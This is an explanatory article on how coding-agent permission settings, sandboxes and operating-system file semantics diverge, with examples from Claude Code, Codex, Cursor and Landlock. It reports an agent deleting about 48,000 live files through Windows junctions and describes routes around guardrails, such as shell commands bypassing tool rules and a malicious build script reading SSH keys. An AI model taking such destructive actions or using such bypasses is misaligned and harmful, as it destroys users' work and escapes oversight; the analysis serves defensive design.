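# Why permission categories such as file access fail to capture what an AI agent's actions do

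## What does an agent's "file access" permission actually cover?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools. It reads files, edits them, runs programs and reacts to the results, often hundreds of times in one session. Coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor are the most common kind, and they usually work on a programmer's computer with the programmer's privileges. Their makers therefore provide permission settings that determine which actions run immediately, which wait for the user's approval and which never run. Most of these settings use broad categories such as "read files", "write files" and "run shell commands". These categories describe the interface an action uses, but often not whether the action will correct a spelling mistake, delete a week's work or copy out a password.

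### The parts of an agent

The model only produces text. A surrounding program, the harness, sends it the user's request and descriptions of the available tools. When the model replies with a tool call, a structured request such as "edit this file" or "run this command", the harness carries it out and returns the result, and the model issues its next call. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of tool that give access to files. Built-in tools use the harness's own code to perform fixed operations, such as reading, writing or searching. The shell tool passes a line of text to the shell, the program that interprets typed commands, so the agent can use it to run any program on the machine, including `rm` to delete files, `git` to manage versions of a project, a compiler, or a script the agent has just written.

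Each running program is a process. Processes access the disk and network by making system calls, which are requests to the kernel, the core of the operating system. A system call can open a file, write bytes, rename a folder or connect to a network address. One process can start others, which make system calls of their own. A sandbox limits which files, devices and network addresses a process and its descendants can reach.

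The standard form of a permission in computer security is a triple of subject, object and right. For example, Alice (subject) may read (right) the payroll file (object). Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, trace this scheme to work by Dennis and Van Horn and by Lampson in the 1960s and 1970s. They point out that it assumed trusted code had fixed in advance what a program would ask for. A payroll program opens the payroll file because a programmer wrote it to do so, whereas an agent chooses its requests as it runs, depending on the text it has read so far.

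A built-in tool call still fits the triple neatly: the agent may read `notes.txt`. A shell command fits it badly. The subject is the agent, the right is "run" and the object is the shell, so the files that the command will open appear nowhere in the permission. The kernel does receive each file's name later, one system call at a time, but by default it treats the request as the user's own, since the agent runs under the user's account. (Some of those names do not even belong to stored files, but to interfaces to the kernel or to a device.)

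### Three guardrails and what each one inspects

Zhong and colleagues sort the protections in current agent harnesses into three types: rules on built-in tools, filters on shell commands, and sandboxes. They also analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files.

Rules on built-in tools apply to the operation and the path. The harness receives both before the tool runs, so its rules can be quite exact. Claude Code, for instance, follows symbolic links (entries that point to another file) and, according to Anthropic, refuses a read if either the requested path or the file it links to matches a deny rule. But these rules cover only the tools that the harness implements, and an agent can do most of the same things through the shell.

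Filters on shell commands work on text. The harness compares the command line with a list of patterns, and a match determines whether it allows the command, refuses it or asks the user. Zhong and colleagues counted about 150 built-in rules in Claude Code and 122, spread over 5,600 lines of code, in the Copilot agent of Microsoft's editor VS Code. Claude Code splits compound commands into their parts and strips wrappers such as `timeout` before matching. But a rule against `git push` still misses the same command with an option between the two words, and Anthropic states that such a rule "isn't a security boundary around the program". Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* calls automatic approval of terminal commands "a best-effort convenience, not a security boundary".

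A sandbox restricts what a process can reach. The operating system enforces the limits on a command and every process it starts, regardless of the command's text. The usual mechanisms are Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap or Landlock on Linux. A sandbox can distinguish one path from another and reading from writing, but it cannot distinguish a write that repairs a file from one that ruins it. Sandboxes also tend to cover only some of an agent's tools. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* explains that Claude Code's sandbox applies to shell commands and their child processes, while separate permission rules govern the built-in file tools.

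Several makers have recently added a model that judges individual calls so that the user does not have to, but this does not limit what a call can do once it is approved. Mistral's documentation for its Vibe agent describes automatic approval as "a classifier, not a sandbox". A call that the classifier classifies as safe runs with the same access as the user's account.

### The same words in five products

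Zhong and colleagues compared six harnesses, but some of the defaults they recorded have since changed. They listed Landlock as the basis of Codex's Linux sandbox, but OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* now lists bubblewrap together with seccomp, a kernel filter on system calls. They also recorded that OpenCode, an open-source agent, asks before it touches paths outside the project. OpenCode now documents a default policy that allows such paths. Cursor's *Run Modes* describes an optional setting, new in October 2026, that makes the agent ask before it reads outside the workspace (the folder it is working in). The table is based on the makers' pages from May to November 2026, with gaps filled from Zhong and colleagues.

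| Product | Built-in file tools | Filter on shell commands | Sandbox for shell commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | Reads in the working directory without asking; asks before edits in Manual mode | Wildcard patterns that deny, ask or allow; a fixed set of read-only commands runs unasked | Opt-in; reads nearly the whole computer, writes to the working directory |
| Codex (OpenAI) | Reads and edits in the workspace without asking; asks before edits elsewhere | Patterns on the start of a command | On by default; writes to the workspace and temporary folders; no network |
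| Cursor (Cursor) | Reads anywhere without asking; saves workspace edits at once, except to configuration files | List of trusted commands; a classifier judges calls that do not use the sandbox | On in the recommended mode; writes to the workspace; network limited to listed hosts |
| VS Code Copilot (Microsoft) | Separate approvals for reading and editing, by file or folder | Patterns for each part of a command; `rm` needs approval | Opt-in |
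| OpenCode (OpenCode) | Separate rules for reading and editing; allows paths outside the project | Wildcard patterns | None |

"Can read files" means different things in different rows, and it can mean two things in a single row. By default, Claude Code's built-in tools ask for permission before reading outside the project, while a shell command in its sandbox can read almost anything on the disk. OpenCode also treats built-in tools and shell commands differently. It checks for outside paths in the files its built-in tools open, but for a shell command it checks only the directory where the command starts.

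### Permissions that contain other permissions

A user who grants one permission often grants others along with it. OpenAI's *Permissions* defines `write` access to a folder as the right to read, modify, create, rename and delete files there. According to Google's *Manage agent permissions*, permission to write files in Android Studio automatically authorises all related sub-tools, and commands like `ls` and `grep` run silently if the agent already has read access.

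It makes sense for permission to write a file to include permission to read it, since an agent can hardly edit a file well without looking at it. For the same reason, a ban on reading should also block writing, though an agent barred from writing may still be allowed to read. In Claude Code, a rule that denies reading a path also blocks the Edit and Write tools there. A user of Google's Antigravity editor reported the reverse in a May 2026 forum post, *Permission Implicit Coverage*. The user had set reading to "always allow" and writing to "always ask", but the editor asked for approval every time the agent tried to read, because the write rule implicitly covered reading too.

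An approval can also cover more paths and arguments than the user specified. In Copilot, approving the prefix `npm run build` covers that command with any other arguments. In Cursor, a user can allow the agent to read `~/notes/*.md`, the Markdown files in one folder, but Cursor gives sandboxed commands access to all of `~/notes` because its sandbox cannot match patterns. Anthropic notes that when someone adds a directory to a Claude Code session for extra material, sandboxed commands can write to it by default.

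Perhaps the least intuitive part is how approval prompts and sandboxes affect each other. When Claude Code's sandbox is on with default settings, shell commands inside it run without a prompt, even if the user has a general rule to ask before every shell command. Anthropic says these commands can therefore modify files without a prompt in cases where the edit tool would have needed approval. Copilot can also approve read-only or sandboxed commands before it checks the user's terminal rules. In Cursor, at least in May 2026, turning off prompts for a command could also remove its confinement, because Cursor said that commands on the user's trusted list skipped the sandbox restrictions.

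A setting's name can suggest that it prevents an effect, such as deleting files, when it only restricts some of the tools that can cause it. According to Cursor's documentation, a setting called "External-File Protection" keeps the agent from adding, editing or removing anything beyond the workspace on its own. After an agent deleted a user's Documents folder, a reply in the Cursor forum thread *Critical incident* explained that this protection limits the file editing tools and does not apply to terminal commands such as `rm`. If that is still true, the protection does not stop the agent from deleting files outside the workspace through the terminal.

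### One build command, from label to consequence

Zhong and colleagues give an example of how much one permission label can cover. An agent working on a program written in Rust runs `cargo build`, the ordinary command for compiling it. One of the project's dependencies, the code by other people that it uses, is malicious and includes a build script, a small program that runs during the build. The script silently reads the user's SSH key, a secret file that lets its holder log in to other machines, and modifies the user's shell configuration, a file of commands that the shell runs whenever it starts.

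All of this falls under the permission category "run a shell command". The command string is more specific, but it is just two harmless words and names no file. Anyone who reads it in an approval prompt will approve it, and probably should, because the agent cannot do its work without building the project.

The attack first becomes visible in the system calls, but only barely. A legitimate build opens many files for reading and creates and writes many others. The malicious script adds a few more calls of the same types, to open and read one file and to open and write to another. Only the paths stand out, and only to someone who knows what those two files are for.

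A list of changed files would give the user a clearer view. It would show compiled output inside the project and one altered configuration file outside it. But it would not show that the agent read the key, because reading a file does not change it.

If the key later leaves the machine, a stranger can use it to log in wherever the user could, and restoring a backup won't undo that. The altered configuration takes effect the next time the user opens a terminal, which may be long after the agent's session has ended. OpenAI's documentation warns that later tools or users can run scripts, build steps and shell start-up files outside the sandbox in which the agent wrote them.

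The guardrails differ in how much of this attack they would stop. Rules on built-in tools don't apply because the agent called none, and Anthropic says its Read and Edit denials do not cover a script that opens files itself. The command `cargo build` contains nothing that a text filter would block. A sandbox with Claude Code's default limits would block the write to the shell configuration, which lies outside the working directory, but it would allow the read of the key unless the user or the product had denied access to its folder. Network settings, rather than file permissions, would then determine whether the key could leave the machine. Codex keeps the network off by default and Claude Code asks about each new domain, while Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* notes that the Copilot sandbox allows outbound connections by default.

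### A mismatch in two directions

The build command shows that a single category covers effects that have little in common. The same effect can also be available under several categories. Wei and Xiong summarize the underlying point as "a permission names an interface; an effect names a consequence", where a consequence is an action on a particular resource, including its recipients and size, rather than any harm that results. Their example is a permission to use `mail.send`, which doesn't specify which mail the agent will send or to whom.

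The table below sorts nine actions from Zhong and colleagues' work by category and by what they do to files. Cursor's deletion tool counts as "write" because OpenAI's definition of "write" includes deleting.

| Action | Category | Exposes a file's contents | Changes a file's contents | Removes a file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in read tool | File read | ✓ | | |
| Built-in edit tool | File write | | ✓ | |
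| Built-in deletion tool | File write | | | ✓ |
| `cat`, which prints a file | Shell | ✓ | | |
| Redirecting output into a file | Shell | | ✓ | |
| `rm` | Shell | | | ✓ |
| `find` with its delete option | Shell | | | ✓ |
| Python script that calls `os.remove` | Shell | | | ✓ |
| `cargo build` with the malicious dependency | Shell | ✓ | ✓ | |
| **Actions with this effect** | | **3** | **3** | **4** |
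| **Categories that lead to it** | | **2** | **2** | **2** |

Suppose a user wants the agent to edit files but never delete them. Forbidding "file write" is both too narrow and too broad, because it stops only one of the four deletions and also disables the edit tool. Forbidding the shell stops the other three deletions, but it leaves the deletion tool working and prevents the agent from running builds and tests. Forbidding both prevents deletion but leaves an agent that can only read. No combination of the three categories allows editing while preventing deletion, even though that is an ordinary thing to want.

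"Network access" has the same defect. GitHub says the default policy of Copilot's local sandbox allows common tasks such as installing dependencies and pushing a branch. That policy therefore lets an agent both download code written by strangers and upload the user's own code.

Developers can close some of these gaps one at a time. Claude Code now applies its Read and Edit denials to redirections and to the shell commands it recognises, including `cat`, `sed` and `tee`, which in effect moves two rows of the table out of the shell category. This closes the most obvious gaps but cannot close them all, because the harness would have to recognise every program that opens a file, including programs the agent has not yet written.

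A sandbox can block access to a file whichever command the agent uses. Every route to a file passes through the kernel, so `cat`, Python and `cargo build` all fail on a path the sandbox denies, and nobody has to list the commands. A sandbox does much less to separate small edits from destructive ones. Inside a folder where the agent may write, correcting a line, emptying a file and deleting it all count as writing. The agent needs write access to that folder to do its job, and the folder usually holds the user's work.

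## Why can opening a "file" act on something that is not stored data?

A rule such as "the agent may read anything but write only in this folder" relies on paths leading to stored data. On Linux, many paths lead to pseudo-files, which represent a running process, a kernel setting or a piece of hardware. Pseudo-files have names, owners and permission bits (the flags that determine who may read, write or execute a file), and programs use them with the same system calls as ordinary files. Permission to read files can therefore let an agent read another program's passwords, and permission to write files can let it restart the computer.

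### Everything is a file

In the early 1970s, the developers of Unix gave disks and tape drives their own entries in the directory tree, a practice usually summarized as "everything is a file." In 1984 Tom Killian described a version of Unix that presented running processes in the same way. Linux gained its own directory of processes, `/proc`, in September 1992, and three months later its developers began adding information there that was unrelated to processes.

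The practice lasted because it saves work. A program that prints or searches text files can also print or search a report on the processor, and an administrator can control who uses a disk by setting ordinary permission bits on its entry. The practice also suits coding agents, since they do much of their work with the same small text tools.

When a program opens a path, the kernel looks up its record of the object there, which points to a table of functions for reading, writing and other operations. For a stored file, these functions belong to the filesystem and read bytes from the disk or write them to it. For an entry in `/proc`, the read function generates text from the kernel's own data when called, and the write function, if there is one, interprets the incoming text and acts on it. A device entry holds little more than a type and two numbers, which the kernel uses to find the right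 driver.

In each case the program gets back a file descriptor, a small number that stands for the open object, and passes it to the same `read` and `write` calls. A monitor that records only "write two bytes to descriptor 5" cannot distinguish adding to a text file from changing a setting.

A file's listed size can also mislead. Many entries in `/proc` show a size of zero because their text doesn't exist until a program reads it. For the same reason, a disk backup doesn't capture what a write to such an entry changed.

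Sometimes opening the entry is enough to affect the machine. Many computers have a watchdog, a timer that restarts the machine if it freezes. Opening `/dev/watchdog` starts the timer, and the machine then restarts unless the program that opened it keeps writing to the device. Normally only an administrator can open it.

### Processes and settings in /proc

The Linux man-pages entry *proc(5)* describes `/proc` as "an interface to kernel data structures". Most files in `/proc` are read-only, but writing to others changes variables in the running kernel.

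On Linux, every process has a directory under `/proc` named after its process ID, and the kernel documentation's *The /proc Filesystem* lists the contents. Entries such as `status` and `statm` show the process's state and memory use, while `cmdline` contains the command that started it. Reading these is mostly harmless, although `cmdline` can expose a password typed as part of the command.

The more sensitive entry `environ` contains the process's environment variables, the named values that a program receives when it starts. Programmers often pass database passwords and access keys this way to avoid storing them in a file, but `/proc` makes them readable as a file. The kernel checks whether the reader would be allowed to inspect the process as a debugger does, which is normally the case for other processes of the same user. An agent that runs under the user's account without a sandbox can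 therefore usually read the environment variables of the user's other programs.

The entry `mem` gives access to the process's memory, which debuggers need. Reading it can expose anything the program holds, such as a decrypted document, and writing to it changes the program while it runs. The kernel applies a stricter version of the check here, and some Linux distributions, including Ubuntu, by default let an ordinary program access only the memory of processes it started. Another entry, `clear_refs`, has no content and exists only so that a program can write to it to reset the kernel's record of which parts of memory the process has recently used.

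Paths in `/proc` do not always refer to the same thing. `/proc/self` leads to the directory of whichever process opens it. If an agent uses a built-in read tool on `/proc/self/environ`, the harness opens the file and gets its own environment, which may include the key for the model's API. If the agent runs `cat` on the same path, it gets the environment of `cat`. The kernel can also give a finished process's number to a new process. According to Linux kernel documentation, a descriptor that a program already holds never switches to the new process. A rule that names the path could end up applying to the new process.

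The rest of `/proc` concerns the whole system. The directory `/proc/sys` contains kernel settings. For example, writing 1 to `/proc/sys/net/ipv4/ip_forward` makes the computer pass on network traffic meant for other machines, as a router does, and writing 0 turns this off. Writing a single character to `/proc/sysrq-trigger` can restart the machine immediately, without saving anything. Writing `mem` to an entry in a related directory, `/sys`, puts the computer to sleep.

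Reading can change things too. When a program reads messages from `/proc/kmsg`, the kernel's message log, the next program to read that entry doesn't get them.

Writing to most system-wide settings takes administrator rights, so an agent on an ordinary user account can't do much damage this way. But agents often run as the administrator inside a container, a packaged environment that shares the host's kernel. The outcome of a write then depends on how the container is set up. Docker, the most widely used container system, makes `/proc/sys` read-only by default.

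### Devices and their control calls

The `/dev` directory contains entries for hardware and for a few devices that exist only in software. The simplest is `/dev/null`, which discards everything written to it. Shell commands often send unwanted output there, so a sandbox that forbids writes outside the project folder has to make an exception for it or break a large share of ordinary commands. `/dev/random` supplies random bytes, and writing to it harmlessly adds data to the kernel's pool of randomness.

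The user's terminal is also a device. Reading from it takes whatever the user types next, so another program waiting for that input won't receive it. Writing to it puts text on the screen, and some character sequences have other effects, such as changing the window's title.

A whole disk also has an entry, often `/dev/sda` or `/dev/nvme0n1`. A program that reads it gets the raw contents of every file on the disk, whatever the permissions on the individual files, though disk encryption, if used, still protects the data from being read. A program with "file write" permission on the entry can destroy any of those files, or the filesystem itself. For this reason, normally only the administrator and a special group can open the entry.

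Programs can do more with a device than read and write data. They can get a terminal's width, open a disc drive's tray or submit a job to a graphics processor. For operations like these, Unix has a catch-all system call, `ioctl`, short for "input/output control". A program passes it an open descriptor, a command number and often some data, and the driver determines what the number means. The division into read and write largely doesn't apply to these commands. For example, a program can eject a disc through a descriptor that it opened only for reading.

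One `ioctl` command inserts characters into a terminal's input as if the user had typed them. An agent's commands may share a terminal with the user's shell, which has no sandbox, so the inserted characters could run there as commands. Modern Linux systems require a special privilege for this `ioctl` command, though administrators can configure this requirement.

### Pipes and sockets

A named pipe has a path, as a file does, but it connects two programs. One program reads what the other writes, and the data never reaches the disk. Each byte can be read only once. The effect of a write depends on the program that reads it. If that program takes commands from the pipe, writing a line to the pipe sends it a command.

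Local sockets, also called Unix sockets, let programs on the same machine exchange data in both directions. Many of them also have a path, but a program has to connect to one rather than open it like a file. Noack (2026), in *[PATCH v3 2/5] landlock*, notes that the kernel refuses a connection if the user lacks the write bit on the socket's entry. The kernel's ordinary rules therefore treat asking a service to do something as writing to a file.

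The service can then do things far beyond the user's own rights. Docker's background service usually runs as the administrator and listens on a local socket. Docker warns that anyone in the group allowed to use this socket effectively has administrator rights, since they can have the service start a container with access to the whole disk. A milder case is the SSH agent, a helper program that keeps a user's login keys in memory. Programs that connect to its socket can have it sign login requests without reading the key themselves. `git push` often works this way. In the earlier example of the malicious build script, blocking access to the key file would keep the key secret but would not by itself stop the script from using the key through this socket.

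On Linux, mounting a folder read-only prevents changes to the stored files and directories inside it, but programs can still connect to a socket there or write to a named pipe.

| Kind of entry | Label | Effect of a read | Effect of a write | Check that applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored file, `notes.txt` | File read or write | Returns stored text | Changes stored text | Permission bits |
| `/proc/<number>/status` | File read | Reports on a process | None | Permission bits; a setting can hide other users' processes |
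| `/proc/<number>/environ` | File read | Reveals environment variables, possibly passwords | None | Whether the reader may inspect the process |
| `/proc/<number>/mem` | File read or write | Reveals a program's memory | Alters a running program | Whether the user may debug the process |
| `/proc/sys/net/ipv4/ip_forward` | File read or write | Shows a setting | Turns traffic forwarding on or off | Administrator rights to write |
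| `/dev/null` | File read or write | Returns nothing | Discards the data | Permission bits, open to all |
| `/dev/random` | File read or write | Returns random bytes | Adds to the pool of randomness | Permission bits, open to all |
| Terminal, `/dev/tty` | File read or write | Takes the user's typing | Shows text or controls the display | Process must be attached to a terminal |
| Whole disk, `/dev/sda` | File read or write | Reveals every file's raw contents | Can destroy any file | Permission bits, normally administrator only |
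| Named pipe | File read or write | Removes data from the pipe | Sends data to another program | Permission bits |
| Local socket with a path | File write | No ordinary read; a connected program receives replies | No ordinary write; a connected program sends requests | Write bit, then the service's own rules |

### How Landlock divided "read" and "write"

Landlock is a Linux interface that lets a program without administrator rights restrict itself and every program it starts afterwards. Its developers have revised the list of file actions that get a separate permission several times since the first version. *Landlock* (Salaün, 2026) now documents 17 file rights. A program names the rights it will restrict, and the kernel then denies those actions except in folders where a rule allows them.

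The first version of Landlock already had separate permissions for creating seven kinds of file-system entry, including directories and devices. The table shows what later versions added. Its kernel numbers up to 7.0 come from Linux man-pages' *landlock(7)*, and the later ones come from developers' messages: Salaün's *[GIT PULL] Landlock update for v7.1-rc1* (2026), *[PATCH v3 00/12] Landlock* and Salaün's *[GIT PULL] Landlock update for v7.3-rc1* (2026).

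| Landlock version | Linux kernel | File rights added | Other controls added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.13 | Execute, read or write a file; list a directory; remove a file; remove a directory; create a regular file, directory, symbolic link, named pipe, socket, character device or block device | |
| 2 | 5.19 | Move or link a file to another directory | |
| 3 | 6.2 | Truncate (shorten or empty) a file | |
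| 4 | 6.7 | | TCP network ports |
| 5 | 6.10 | Send control calls (`ioctl`) to a device | |
| 6 | 6.12 | | Signals to outside processes; connections to their sockets that have no path |
| 7 | 6.15 | | Settings for logging refusals |
| 8 | 7.0 | | Applying a policy to all threads of a program |
| 9 | 7.1 | Connect to a socket that has a path | |
| 10 | 7.2 | | UDP network ports; quieter logs |
| 11 | 7.3 | | Blocking gains in privilege as the sandbox takes effect |
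| 12 | Documented in October 2026 | | Capabilities and namespaces |

Truncation shows how hard it is to guess an effect from a right's name. Linux lets a program empty a file while opening it only for reading, provided that the user may write to it. The first two versions of Landlock could not prevent this, so a program could wipe a file's contents even under a complete ban on writing.

The new permission to truncate files overlapped with the existing permission to write to them. Programs that overwrite a file usually empty it first, so permission to write is often useless without permission to truncate. On some filesystems, a program with only permission to write can also shorten a file. Salaün strongly recommends granting both permissions or neither, which in practice makes them a single permission again.

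Landlock attaches its rules to folders, so moving a file to another folder changes which rules apply to it. The first version therefore forbade all such moves. Since version 2, a program can have permission to move files between folders, but the kernel still refuses any move that would give the program more rights over the file than it had before.

The right to connect to sockets was added about five years after the first version. Until then, a program barred from reading or writing anything in a folder could still connect to a service whose socket was there. Even now, the right applies only to services outside the sandbox, so programs inside it can continue to communicate with each other.

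With these 17 rights, a sandbox can enforce the rule that the broad categories could not express, that an agent may edit files but never delete them. It would grant writing and truncation in the project folder and withhold the right to remove files. But this would work badly because Landlock treats renaming a file as removing it, and many programs save by writing a new copy and renaming it over the old one. Git updates its own records this way, so it would fail. The agent could also still erase a file's contents without deleting the file, and the user would lose the same work.

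### What Landlock still cannot restrict

Salaün lists several families of system calls that Landlock can't yet restrict. They include `chmod` and `chown`, which change a file's permissions and owner, `utime`, which changes its timestamps, and `stat`, which reports its size and other details. A sandboxed program that isn't allowed to read a private file can still find out its size. If the user owns the file, the program can also change its permission bits so that other accounts on the machine can read it.

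Landlock's device right is still coarse. It allows a program either all of a driver's commands or none, except for a few common commands that it never blocks, including the ones that freeze and unfreeze a filesystem. It also applies only to devices that the program opens after the restriction takes effect, so it doesn't affect the open terminal that an agent's command usually inherits from the harness. Salaün advises closing inherited terminals on older systems, where inserting fake keystrokes may not require a special privilege.

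Landlock also doesn't allow explicit rules for the pipes and sockets that appear in another process's `/proc` directory, but it protects them indirectly. A sandboxed process may inspect another process only if that process is under at least the same restrictions, and the kernel applies this condition to sensitive `/proc` entries too. This stops the sandboxed process from reading the environment variables of the user's other programs without a rule that mentions `environ`, and it is probably a better defence than a list of paths would be.

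Landlock's newest controls take the same approach to capabilities, which are separate portions of the administrator's power, and namespaces, which give a process its own view of things like the network or the list of processes. *[RFC PATCH v1 11/11] landlock*, a draft of the controls' documentation, describes them as "broad operations enforced at single kernel chokepoints". By controlling one such point, Landlock also controls everything that depends on it, and it automatically denies any capability that a later kernel adds. This is useful because Linux changes quickly. Vaughan-Nichols (2026) reports in *Linux 7.3 is the biggest kernel ever and delivers faster storage* that version 7.3 contained a record 18,765 changes. But the controls are imprecise, because a rule can allow or forbid the use of a capability but can't limit that use to a particular file or device.

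The same sandbox can also be weaker on a machine with an older kernel. Salaün encourages developers to check which version of Landlock the kernel supports and use whatever rights are available, since partial protection is better than none. A program that follows this advice on an unmodified 5.15 kernel cannot restrict truncation, device commands or sockets, and the user has no obvious way of knowing this unless the program reports it.

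### Smaller versions of /proc and /dev

A sandbox can use `/proc` options to leave out most entries instead of writing a rule for each one. The `hidepid` option can block access to other users' process directories or hide them altogether. It was designed to protect users from each other, so it does little to restrict an agent that runs under the user's own account. The `subset=pid` option, available since Linux 5.8, removes everything that isn't about processes, including the kernel settings.

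For agents it helps more to put the command in its own process namespace with a new `/proc`. That `/proc` then lists only the processes in the namespace, so the command can't see the user's other programs or their environments. Bubblewrap, the tool behind Codex's Linux sandbox, can do this. It can also create a small `/dev` that has the terminal, `/dev/null`, the random devices and a few other harmless entries, but no disks. The equivalent for sockets is to leave their folder out of the sandbox, since making the folder read-only isn't enough.

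These restrictions can break legitimate work. A debugger inside the sandbox can't attach to a server that the user started outside it. If `/proc` is mounted with `subset=pid`, the `free` command can't report available memory, because it reads `/proc/meminfo`. Tests that start containers fail without Docker's socket. An agent that programs a microcontroller needs the `/dev` entry for the USB port, and the Android emulator needs `/dev/kvm` to run at a reasonable speed.

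Graphics processors are probably the most common case, since so much machine learning depends on them. Programs send them work through device files such as `/dev/nvidia0` or those in `/dev/dri`, mostly with `ioctl` calls. A sandbox with a minimal `/dev` lacks these files, so a training script either stops or falls back to the much slower CPU. Inside the sandbox, this looks like a faulty driver, and an agent could waste a lot of time trying to repair it.

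The user can add the missing entries, but Landlock then can't allow computation without also allowing the driver's other commands. Salaün recommends allowing device control only on the files that need it. For a graphics processor, that still means trusting the agent's programs with everything the driver accepts through those entries.

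## Does the same permission mean the same thing on Linux, macOS and Windows?

A rule about paths can go wrong with ordinary stored files too. An agent's settings usually count deleting a file, renaming it, overwriting it and following a link all as "file write". Linux, macOS and Windows check different permissions for these operations, and the same command can leave the disk in a different state. A user who copies a settings file from a Mac to a Windows laptop may therefore get different protection, or none.

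### Four operations under one label

The table shows the usual behaviour for an ordinary user account, according to the Linux and Apple manual pages and Microsoft's developer documentation. It assumes each system's standard filesystem, which is ext4 on Linux, APFS on macOS and NTFS on Windows.

| Operation | Linux | macOS | Windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a file | Needs write permission on the folder | Same, but an access list can grant or deny deletion | Needs the delete right on the file or the "delete child" right on the folder |
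| Delete a read-only file | Succeeds | Succeeds, unless the file is locked | Normally fails |
| Delete a file that another program has open | Removes the name; the program keeps the data until it closes the file | Same as Linux | Fails unless the other program allowed deletion when it opened the file |
| Rename a file to a name already in use | Replaces the existing file | Same as Linux | Fails unless the program asks for replacement |
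| Overwrite a file | Needs write permission on the file | Same, plus the user's consent in some folders | Needs the write right; fails if another program has reserved the file |
| Write through a symbolic link | Changes the target | Same as Linux | Same as Linux |
| Delete a symbolic link | Removes only the link | Same as Linux | Same as Linux |
| Save `config.json` beside `Config.json` | Creates a second file | Overwrites the first | Overwrites the first |

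On Linux and macOS, a file's name belongs to the folder that contains it, so deleting a file is a change to the folder. Marking the file read-only therefore prevents overwriting but not deletion. Windows has a separate right for deletion, so a user can let an agent edit a file without letting it delete the file. But renaming requires the same right, so withholding it would cause the same problems with saving as it does under Landlock. macOS puts a "deny delete" entry on standard folders such as Documents, which prevents deletion of the folder itself but not of the files in it.

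If a file with the new name already exists, Python's `os.rename` silently replaces it on Linux and macOS but raises an error on Windows. An agent could test a clean-up script on Windows, see it fail safely, and then lose a file when the same script runs on a Linux server.

Windows gives open files some accidental protection. For example, a spreadsheet normally can't be deleted while it is open in Excel. On Linux the deletion succeeds without a warning, and a program that has the file open may keep writing to it even though the file no longer has a name. The data is lost when the program closes the file.

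Knowing the operating system isn't always enough to predict how it will treat file names. A Mac's owner can format a disk so that upper and lower case count as different, and Windows has a similar setting for individual folders. Windows may also give a file a second, shorter name for old programs to use. A rule that compares paths as text can therefore miss a file it was meant to cover. It is safer to use the filesystem to find which file a path leads to.

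### Features of a single system

On Windows, a junction looks like a folder but leads to another folder on the same computer. It is one kind of reparse point, an entry with a tag that makes Windows handle it specially when a program opens it. OneDrive uses another kind for files it keeps online. Opening one of these files downloads it, and deleting it also deletes the online copy.

On Windows, any user can create a junction, but creating a symbolic link requires administrator rights or a developer setting. Some developer tools, such as the package manager pnpm, therefore use junctions on Windows and symbolic links elsewhere. Programs that check for symbolic links can overlook junctions. Python's usual test for a symbolic link returns false for a junction, and its standard library had no simple test for junctions until version 3.12 in 2023.

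Windows also reserves some names for devices, including `CON`, `COM1` and `NUL`, which discards output as `/dev/null` does on Linux. If an agent uses a Linux shell to run a command written for Windows, output meant for `NUL` ends up in an ordinary file of that name.

A file on NTFS can hold extra data, called alternate data streams, alongside its main contents. Windows uses one to record that a file came from the internet. Ordinary folder listings don't show these streams or count their size, and Git doesn't store them. An agent that writes to a stream has changed the file, but anyone who opens the file sees the same text as before.

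The Windows registry, a database of settings for the system and its programs, has its own permissions, so a rule about files doesn't cover it. Writing one value there can make a program start at every login. On Linux or macOS, doing this usually requires changing a file. PowerShell, the main Windows shell, presents the registry as a drive, so its `Remove-Item` command can delete a file or a registry key, depending on the path.

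macOS has no `/proc`. Programs get information about processes through system calls instead, so a list of forbidden `/proc` paths protects nothing on a Mac. On the other hand, macOS has privacy permissions that apply on top of the permission bits. An app needs the user's consent to open files in the Desktop, Documents and Downloads folders, among other places. The system generally assigns this consent to the app that the user started, and an agent's commands inherit it from the terminal. The same agent may be able to read Documents from one terminal app and not from another. The consent covers the whole folder and doesn't separate reading from deleting.

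A similar consent governs Apple Events, the messages one Mac app uses to control another. Claude Code's sandbox blocks them by default. Anthropic warns that if the user allows them, sandboxed commands can start other applications outside the sandbox without a prompt. The macOS consent prompt appears only when a command tries to control an application that is already running.

### The deletion of 48,000 files

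In September 2026 a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reported the post, which has since disappeared from Reddit. Antipov (2026) notes in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* that nobody has independently confirmed the developer's numbers.

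The developer was using the agent to repair software that analyses historical stock-options data. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the first ten of eleven repair jobs went well. The last was to rebuild a "mirror", a copy of the project for testing repairs without touching the originals. The existing script couldn't update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote a new one that would delete the old mirror before rebuilding it. The old mirror contained 614 junctions to folders in the live project.

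Suppose that `mirror\prices` was one of these junctions and led to `live\prices` (the names are invented). The deletion would then have gone as follows:

1. The script lists the contents of `mirror` and finds `prices`, which looks like a folder.
2. It goes into `mirror\prices` to empty it. Windows reads the junction's tag and continues in `live\prices`.
3. The script finds a file there and asks Windows to delete `mirror\prices\2019.csv`. This path begins with `mirror`, so it satisfies a rule that allows deletion only in the mirror.
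4. Windows checks the permissions of the file that the path leads to. It belongs to the developer, and the agent runs under the developer's account, so Windows deletes `live\prices\2019.csv`.

According to Antipov, the script left the junctions in place and deleted the live files they pointed to. Deleting a junction itself would have removed only the pointer. The script's log recorded 55,550 deleted files, of which only 7,332 belonged to the mirror. The agent reported that it had broken something, but by then the script had finished.

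The deletion also reached the live project's `.git` folder, where Git keeps the history. InternetUA reports that Git's index survived but the stored contents were gone, so Git could list thousands of file names but couldn't restore the files. The developer had no up-to-date copy on another machine. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes strong criticism of this on Reddit. The critics have a point, because a backup would have limited the loss, but it wouldn't have made the rule any more accurate.

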